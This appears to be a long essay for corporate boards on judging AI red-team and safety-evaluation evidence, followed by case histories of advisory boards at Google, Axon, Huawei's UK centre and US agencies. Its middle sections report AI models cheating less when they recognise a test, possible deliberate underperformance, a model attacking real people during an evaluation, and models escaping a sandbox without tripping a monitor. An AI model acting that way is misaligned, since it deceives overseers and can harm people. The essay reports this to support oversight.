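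One defence that relied on extra training let through 2% of attacks on a fixed test but 96% in the retest. Even the most resistant of the filters failed 71% of the time. Against one of the hidden checks, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks would still have succeeded against a board that relied on secrecy.

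The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of defences, and the participants succeeded in every scenario. The researchers compared them with an automated attack on a selected set of scenarios. The automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair because it sets one program against hundreds of people, but real systems do face hundreds of people.

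The 90% figure is not a forecast for a company's own product, for two reasons. The defences faced different tests, so their scores aren't comparable, and the researchers deliberately gave the attackers ample resources. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The effort matters a great deal to a board, because a criminal who needs a month to get past one company's safeguards may well go after another company. Nasr and colleagues regard filters as a limited but useful part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

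The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, has published one measure of the effort an attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025, reports that AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. "It took skilled testers seven hours" is more useful to a director than "95% of known attacks fail", and a company can less easily inflate it by fixing old attacks, though it still depends on which testers the company hired.

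The results of a much larger public competition can support very different headlines. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' policies. Agents are models that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times across 22 frontier models, or in about 3.4% of attempts, a rate that might look tolerable in a board paper.

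The organisers also counted how many kinds of forbidden behaviour an attacker could produce, and those results were much worse. With a single query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. The 3.4% success rate includes every entrant's clumsy first tries, while a real attacker can copy the attempts that worked. The attacks also transferred well to models outside the competition. A board that hears a low success rate per attempt should therefore ask how many of the behaviours the company most wants to prevent happened at least once.

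These are 2025 results on 2025 models, and developers have had time to improve their defences, but the method is not out of date. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust, and that the most testers can do is try very hard to break it and fail. The value of a clean result therefore depends mostly on how hard the testers tried, which management's summary often leaves out.

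### When the model recognises the test

So far the attackers have been people, or programs working for them. Companies also test whether a model will misbehave on its own, for example by concealing a mistake or leaving the environment meant to contain it. Those results have an extra weakness, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

Models now commonly suspect or recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one AISI test before release, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra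 showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being evaluated, unless OpenAI changes course.

Apollo Research (2026), one of the outside organisations that test OpenAI's models, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise when it is being tested could look harmless in evaluations and act differently once in use. Such a model could also perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz raised that possibility when GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than earlier models on some biology tests, though he said his worry came more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores.

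It is harder to establish how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test than how often it recognises one. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high for test awareness, against between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. A high score means that an investigator using tools to read the model's internal states connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The complaint is fair, and directors could make it too, because a report that "the model often noticed" tells them that the results are unreliable but not in which direction.

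A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated 34% of the time in an environment that invited cheating, but 7% of the time when one added line said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, chosen because it was likely to show a change, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, announced tests would understate cheating almost five-fold.

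*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a substantial one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

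The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In peralice's experiment, the model was given a line saying that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which is close to stating the test's purpose. A model that guesses the purpose correctly may behave well just for the test, while one that guesses wrongly may ignore a warning because it mistakes it for part of a puzzle. If so, a board can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

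A model's belief that it was only being tested is a poor excuse for bad results. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

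When a model suspects it is being tested, a board has more reason to doubt clean results than failures. The 3/n rule works only if the test resembles real use, so 300 clean runs in which the model suspected a test put an upper limit only on how often it misbehaves when it suspects one. OpenAI made a similar concession six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Tests of a separate filter lose less value, because a filter that only sorts text into allowed and forbidden has little scope to act differently when tested. Directors could sensibly ask which clean results concern the filter and which concern the model's own conduct.

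Boards can also ask for evidence from outside the test. OpenAI, in *How we measure alignment* (2026), pairs its fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who actively try to provoke bad behaviour. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One such property is that models write down their reasoning when the work is difficult. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

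AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reported. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. Counting refusals, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of episodes. A manager could show a board either figure. The 45% is more relevant to the risk from a model already trying to escape, and the 16% to how often an instruction to escape would work. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a board has some reason to pay for a stronger sandbox as well as a better monitor.

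### Whether another panel would decide the same way

Two equally qualified boards might reach different decisions even if both got everything they asked for: the full log, the number of separate ideas, and evidence from real use. Few boards will ever find out whether this applies to them, because a company has only one board. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested this on their own reviewers.

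In 2014 the conference received 1,678 papers. The organisers picked about 170 at random and sent each to two committees, which did not see each other's work. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment as programme chairs, reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers. In 2021 the conference, by then several times larger, repeated the experiment with 10% of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 23% of them.

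Much of that agreement is inevitable because the conference rejects most papers. In round numbers, if each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24, they agree on only 12 acceptances, and each accepts 12 papers that the other rejects. About half of the accepted list would change if somebody ran the process again, which is what the organisers found in 2021. Committees that accepted 24 papers at random would disagree about 36. The experts did better than chance, but on this measure they were closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

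*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* also found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and how often they were later cited. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process identified poor papers well but not good ones. If oversight boards are similar, directors will mostly agree about a model that obviously isn't ready, but their decision on a borderline model will depend heavily on which directors take part. A company is unlikely to bring many obviously unready models to its board, so most of the models the board reviews may be borderline.

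The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Conference reviewers choose the best papers for a limited number of places, whereas a board can approve every model or none. Reviewers judge originality and interest, which are partly matters of taste, but whether an outsider can send commands to the power company is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet. A wrongly rejected paper goes to another conference, but a wrongly approved model could do damage before anyone recalls it. Board members can also question the people who wrote the summary over months or years, and learn which managers are optimistic. That should make a board more consistent than a conference committee, though it also means its members receive the same filtered account and could all make the same mistake.

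Directors can't assume that more discussion will settle a disagreement about residual risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of various catastrophes, then spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The debate did little to close the gap. A release decision is narrower and easier to check, so directors shouldn't expect an eight-fold difference over whether a filter works.

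Reviewers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and found limited agreement when several reviewers rated the same conversations. A success rate therefore depends on who judged the attacks. Many testers use automated graders to save time, but Nasr and colleagues warn that these are also unreliable because they are models that an attack can fool.

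A board could measure its own consistency with very little effort. Each member could write down a decision and a rough probability of serious harm before the discussion starts, and the chair could keep the slips. If five directors estimate 1% and one estimates 20%, the board learns of a disagreement that a later unanimous vote would have hidden.

A board's decisions also depend on how it combines its members' judgments. In 2014 NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, which in the round numbers above means 36 acceptances out of 100. If both committees had had to agree, it would have accepted 12. A conference can tolerate the generous rule, but a company releasing a model that can break into well-protected systems might prefer the strict one, where two small panels read the same evidence separately and both must approve.

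### What testers report about their work

Experiments can show that a defence fails, but not why a company chose to test that defence rather than another. The best sources on that choice are people who do the testing or have watched it closely.

For *AI Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming and observed three public events. They found that arguments about method, such as when to test and who should take part, quickly lead to arguments about whose interests the test protects and who decides what counts as harmful behaviour. They want the public to have more ways to help judge AI's harms than attacking finished systems. In the invented case, the testers attacked a product whose design the company had already settled. They could find that a hidden instruction reached the scheduling software, but nobody had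 asked them whether the model should have had access to that software.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is a Carnegie Mellon University review of industry cases and the research literature. The exercises that companies called red teaming differed in what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and their purpose was often vague. Companies had no common practice for reporting findings, disclosing them or fixing the problems, so a company's statement that it red-teamed a model doesn't by itself show what was tested or what was done about the results. Feffer and colleagues think the method is valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk, as some companies and officials do, comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but do little.

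Microsoft's own testers give a more favourable account, as one would expect, but they agree on much. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it. They distinguish red teaming from running a fixed set of safety tests, which can't anticipate new kinds of harm, and they say securing an AI system is never complete. They aim to make attacks take more effort through repeated rounds of breaking and fixing. AISI's measure of hours suits that aim much better than a pass mark does.

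The choice of testers affects what they find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three of the largest public exercises so far, including a US pilot in autumn 2024 and an exercise in Singapore. The US pilot, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST, was open to any US resident, and participants tried to produce as many violations as they could from three language models. The Singapore exercise looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. A team of English-speaking security engineers might be excellent at breaking a filter but never notice that a model insults people in Tamil. A member of the public who notices the insult probably can't tell a utility whether its control software is safe.

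Time and money also limit testing. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models, while the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. A test plan that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the board's summary shows the same number of attempts.

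AISI also drew on 25 expert interviews for a 2026 report on whether oversight is getting harder, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The report covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, and argues that how well these are done will determine how far people can trust AI systems with longer and more independent work. Its subject is wider than red teaming, but it supports the same advice, that a board should not base a decision on pre-release testing alone.

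The testers' accounts and the experiments agree most clearly on the importance of human testers. Human participants broke every defence in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, and Microsoft's team, which uses automation to cover more ground, still considers human judgment crucial. They also agree that a fixed list of attacks can't replace a determined opponent. According to the interviews, the company that wants to release the model often chooses the target, the time limit and the definition of success before the first attack, and no success rate will reveal this.

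### What a board without technical staff can still ask

The Carnegie Mellon review ends with a bank of questions for people planning a red-team exercise. Directors need a shorter set that they can put to management after the exercise, even if they can't read the log themselves.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what useful answers look like. SecureBio, an outside group, examined whether the model could help someone misuse biology and whether its safeguards would prevent that. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026.

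1. Who attacked the system, and who decided whether an attack had worked? SecureBio's staff are specialists in biological risk, so their findings carry weight on that subject and very little on, say, attacks on a power grid. If the company's own engineers did the testing, or a model did the grading, directors should know that before they hear the percentage.

2. How long did the testers have, and how many separate ideas did they try? SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That left some time to fix a problem but not much to rethink a design. A director can also ask what the testers would have done with another two weeks.

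3. What access did they have? OpenAI gave SecureBio the model with its full safeguards, with one layer of biological filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards at all. This turned out to matter. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models in a similar state had refused. The version with full safeguards refused throughout, so testers who saw only the finished product would have missed the weakness behind the filters. Directors should also ask whether the testers knew how the defences worked, since a serious attacker may find out.

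4. What was out of scope, and who chose to leave it out? An assessment of biological misuse doesn't cover theft of the model, or incidents during internal testing such as the Hugging Face break-in. The answer to look out for is that nobody decided, and that the team simply tested what it tested last time.

5. What did the company fix, and did anyone attack the fix? After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. That is a good result and a quick one. It is also a replay of a known test, so a careful director would ask whether anybody had since written new requests with the fix in mind. If management rejected a fix, as the invented company rejected human confirmation of each command, the director should ask what it was and why.

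6. Did the model show signs of recognising the tests, and what has it done in real use? "We don't know" is an acceptable answer here for a new model, and it is a reason to start with fewer customers, or to set a date on which the board will look at the monitoring records and decide again.

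## Case histories of boards that could only advise

A director who dislikes management's answers to those six questions may be able to vote against the release, but members of an advisory board can only record their objections and hope that somebody acts on them. Companies and governments have run such boards for more than twenty years, on subjects from police weapons to bird flu. Six of them show fairly well what happens when the host can reject the board's advice.

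### Google's council, 2019

Google announced its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a mathematician, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's Kent Walker wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider the hardest questions that came up under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. It would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described Google as hoping to get past the moral hazards of AI without press scandals or employee protests.

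Google's AI ethics council lasted nine days. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove James over her comments about trans people and her organisation's positions, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. The economist Alessandro Acquisti withdrew, saying the council wasn't the right forum for him. Another member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, made things worse by saying she knew worse about one of the others, according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. On 4 April, Google ended the council with a note at the top of the web page that had announced it, before the members had seen any projects or given any advice.

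Walker's announcement did not explain how Google chose the members, what they could ask to see, or whether the company would have to answer them. So people could argue only about who was on the council. The employees had no more formal power than the council, but Google depends on them to build its products, and they changed its plans in just over a week.

### Axon's board and the two decisions it is known for

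Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon and more body cameras than any other US firm, had already come through a similar dispute when it set up an AI ethics board in 2018. It invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. A coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP wrote to the new board instead. It argued that live face recognition on body cameras would be unethical under any safeguards, and that people from heavily policed neighbourhoods should be central to the review.

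The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) includes the full letter. In the report, the members also conceded that their group was less diverse than it should be. Axon picked the first members, then added others they suggested. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, privacy, civil liberties and policing.

Axon wanted advice from the board and ruled out giving it formal power to approve products. The members instead drew up operating principles, written as promises from the company. Axon would discuss any product that raised ethical concerns with them before launching it. It would also explain what its algorithms were for, what data it had trained them on, and how people might misuse them. The non-disclosure agreements covered products in development, but only until Axon made them public.

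At first the members had too much to review. Axon's presentations took up much of the early meetings, and the board once heard about a product shortly before the meeting where it was due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance. It also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school whose director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. The centre took over drafting agendas and preparing material. Funding a centre to do this is a cheap way to stop management from writing the agenda, and most boards could copy it. By the time of the first report, the members said Axon had always provided the information they asked for.

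#### Face recognition

The board's main advice in 2019 was that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour, and the members thought Axon should not use it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. They also thought no jurisdiction should adopt it without an open, democratic process. Axon agreed to keep face matching off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

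This is probably the best-known success of an advisory board in AI, though Axon gave up little at the time by following the advice. It had told the members that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning for a whole shift. The board had advised Axon early, which its members thought essential because a design is easier to change before anyone has built it. But early advice is also easier to accept, so a company's willingness to take it is weak evidence of what the company will do when money and publicity are at stake.

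Other changes may have cost Axon more. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board's influence with the withdrawal of a new tool for collecting social media data and Axon's support for laws on licence-plate readers.

#### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) gives the departing members' account of what followed. A subcommittee did research and consulted Axon's staff for over a year, and the company agreed that the board would publish a full report. The members decided to judge only the most persuasive use, in which an officer faces an armed person. Officers in that position often use a gun because a Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so a Taser on a drone might prevent a death.

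The board then designed the safest pilot it could. A human would make every decision to fire, and a lock would prevent the shot until a supervisor confirmed that it complied with the rules. Elected local lawmakers would have to authorise the programme, and Axon could disable the equipment of any customer that misused it. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence. Only three studies had tested cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, for example, officers' total use of force rose by 10% and their use of guns did not fall.

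Even with every safeguard in place, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The four in favour pointed out that US police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year, and thought a trial in a few cities could show whether drones would help. The majority took that argument seriously but did not trust the customers, because the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies vary widely in quality. One study found that in any given year, Florida police agencies employed about 1,100 officers whom an agency had previously fired. Requiring a supervisor to approve each shot does little good if nobody enforces the rule. AI security boards face the same problem whenever a safeguard depends on the customer's staff, as it would if staff at the invented utility had to confirm each command.

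Less than three weeks after the vote, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop shootings in schools. A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, nine days earlier. The board had discussed schools only briefly and had never evaluated the idea. Axon told the members shortly before going public, and Friedman "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult them first, he told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. (Some later accounts give eight resignations, or a board of eleven, but the statement carries nine names.)

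Axon paused the project that day, according to the Associated Press' *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). The members had spent a year on the question, held a formal vote and pleaded in private, but the company had gone ahead with its announcement. Their resignations worked immediately, but members can use that form of pressure only once.

The members who resigned could explain why largely because Axon had announced the drone publicly. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, and the only product information in their report was what the company had already made public. If Axon had abandoned its promise of a public report and kept developing the drone quietly, the members might have had to resign without saying why.

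#### After the resignations

In September 2022 Axon set up a replacement, an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council that reviews a limited number of products each year. Axon calls it independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. When The Markup checked a year later, the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website and the new council had published none. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone, but it still described robots with less-lethal weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of military drones.

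The promise on face recognition lasted six years. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that recognise faces, in partnership with Axon. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called this a limited trial. The cameras were used to look for about 7,000 people on two watch lists, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Around 50 officers wore them but didn't learn of any match while on patrol, because staff analysed the results later at the station.

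Smith said the technology had become much more accurate and called the trial early research. He has a point, since the board's 2019 advice was about the technology available then. But Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which is close to admitting that it has not met the board's condition of equal performance. Friedman objected that the company had simply found a police force willing to go ahead. He had to ask for the test results through a reporter, whereas in 2019 he could have asked to see them in confidence.

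### The board that watched Huawei

The British government used an advisory board to check Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that it didn't fully trust. Huawei had supplied parts of the UK's phone and broadband networks for years. In 2010 the company opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where about 40 people look for flaws in its products. Huawei owns the centre, but the staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

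An oversight board has supervised the centre since 2014. Its chair is the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from government departments and British telecoms companies. The board must make sure the centre is competent and independent, and advise the prime minister's National Security Adviser on that basis. It cannot order Huawei to fix anything or tell a phone company what to buy.

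The board's members had far better evidence than those of Axon's board. The centre evaluated 42 products and four complete network installations in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical work, and security-cleared staff from the accountants Ernst & Young audited its independence every year.

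#### From reassurance to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's advice became steadily less reassuring. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". By 2017–18, the board could give "only limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*. The next year it found further serious defects in Huawei's engineering. The 2020 report added that the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix them.

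Huawei's deputy chair sat on the board when it reached these conclusions, and the members agreed the 2020 report unanimously. This obvious conflict of interest could have produced much softer reports. It probably didn't because the board's chair came from an intelligence agency, security-cleared engineers supplied the evidence, and Huawei needed British customers more than it needed favourable reports.

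An intelligence official chaired the board, but its 2020 and 2021 reports have no secret annex, and the members said that each contains their full assessment. The centre's detailed technical findings went separately to the NCSC and the phone companies, which needed them to manage the risks. For example, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, attributes them to very poor code, and reports that Huawei had fixed them all, but it doesn't name the product or show the code.

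The public explanation also made clear that the board had found bad engineering. Its fifth report ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects, Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. A reader given only the phrase "limited assurance" about a Chinese supplier might well have assumed sabotage.

#### What Huawei fixed

Huawei responded well to specific complaints. It dealt with every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. It also made progress in fixing the many circuit boards that an old operating system had left easier to attack. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of these boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% to do. The oversight board called this remarkable in a pandemic, since engineers often had to visit the equipment in person.

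But the centre kept finding new flaws, and the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality in 2020, a year that would have looked excellent judged only by the number of vulnerabilities fixed.

The audits also show how a host can weaken a board by accident. The centre's managing director needed a letter from Huawei giving him authority over money and hiring. The letter for 2020 expired on 20 December with no replacement ready, though Huawei later supplied one. Huawei also delivered six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested that year late, but the board found that the delays did no harm. The board was more worried that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and it insisted that no contract or negotiation should constrain that choice.

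The government made its largest decision about Huawei in July 2020, when ministers decided to remove the company's equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. They acted after new US sanctions made it doubtful that the NCSC could still vouch for some future products. The oversight board had no input into that year's decisions, according to the foreword to its own report. Its reports may have made ministers more willing to act, but six years of them had not led to a ban. A telecoms security law passed in 2021 gave the government direct powers over equipment from risky suppliers. The board's terms of reference stayed the same and did not include enforcing those powers.

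### Two American boards that lost their members on the same day

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyberattacks the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and began work in 2022 with 15 members. About half were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the rest came from outside government, including employees of Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, so a company could refuse to help.

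The board's third inquiry was into Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, Microsoft's competitor in cloud computing, and stood aside from the inquiry.

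Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena. In a September 2023 blog post, the company had told customers how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for that explanation, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board never learned how the hackers got the key. In its report, published in April 2024, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, called the company's security culture inadequate, and made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

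A month later, Microsoft's chief executive told employees to put security ahead of other work, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a congressional committee for every problem in the report. This was an impressive response to a board with no formal power over the company, but the US government is one of Microsoft's most important customers, and Smith was answering politicians who could make the government buy elsewhere.

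However, the board did not choose its subjects freely. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies through a software supplier. The department instead had it examine a flaw in widely used software, and the board never reported on SolarWinds. An inquiry into SolarWinds would have had to examine the government's own failures.

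#### The Homeland Security AI board

In April 2024 the same department set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, a state governor and a mayor. The board itself had no power, even over the companies its members ran.

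The members did not review red-team results or particular models. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public bodies. Dividing up the work was sensible, because a developer and a utility can each assume that the other has tested a safeguard. But no one had the job of checking whether the companies followed the framework, and several of the executives who helped shape it worked for companies that would have had to pay for stricter requirements.

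On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the acting head of the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, which left both boards with no members. The memo cited the misuse of resources. The cyber board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that broke into several large US phone companies, and no report followed. By the middle of 2025 the department had not appointed new members to the cyber board. In 2026 six companies signed the White House accord, which moved the work of oversight to their own boards of directors. Four of the six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, had held seats on the AI board.

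### Bird flu and the details nobody could withhold

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had to answer the question AI boards worry about most, whether to let people read something dangerous. The US government set it up in 2004 to advise on biological research that others might misuse. Its members were mostly scientists, with some experts in law and security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran it.

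In 2011 the government asked the board about two papers that scientific journals were considering. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the confirmed human cases. The NIH had helped fund both teams.

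After reading the manuscripts, the members recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. They couldn't say how likely an attack or an accident was, but they thought the possible harm, a pandemic with an extraordinary death rate, justified caution. The journals were willing to consider leaving out the details if the government found a way to get the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds.

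That condition was very hard to meet. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries could be trusted, and then make sure they did not pass the papers on. The government had no system for this. US policy since the 1980s had been that federally funded research should be either classified or open, and this work was not classified. Export controls exempt research that scientists intend to publish, so withholding the methods could have meant that a scientist needed a licence to email them abroad. Freedom of information requests might have made public any copies the government held. The information had also already begun to spread, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and reviewers had copies of both papers.

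In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that withholding part of the papers was impractical and favoured publishing them in full after a delay. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. The members also learned more about how the mutations could help countries watch for a pandemic, and the government had just announced a policy for reviewing risky research at an earlier stage. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published within three months.

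The board reversed itself partly because it had better evidence, which is a good reason to change its mind, and partly because its first recommendation depended on a distribution system that didn't exist. A board that wants an AI developer to withhold a finding could avoid the second problem if, before voting, it named the people who should receive the finding and checked whether anyone could deliver it to them.

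One of the six dissenters on Fouchier's paper, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that it had set up the March meeting to produce the outcome it got, with too few speakers to argue for caution. The NIH rejected the charge. Either way, the agency had paid for the experiments and was also choosing what the board would hear about them. In 2014 the NIH replaced 11 of the board's longest-serving members at once, calling it routine turnover.

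### When a host took the advice

Boards got their best results when somebody else had power over the company involved. Congress and federal customers could hurt Microsoft. Huawei knew that the agency whose head chaired the board also advised British phone companies on what to buy. People outside Axon did not know about its board's 8–4 vote until the company itself made the matter public. Axon paused its drone programme when the resignations made national news, and The Markup reported that a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, later asked other investors to vote to end it.

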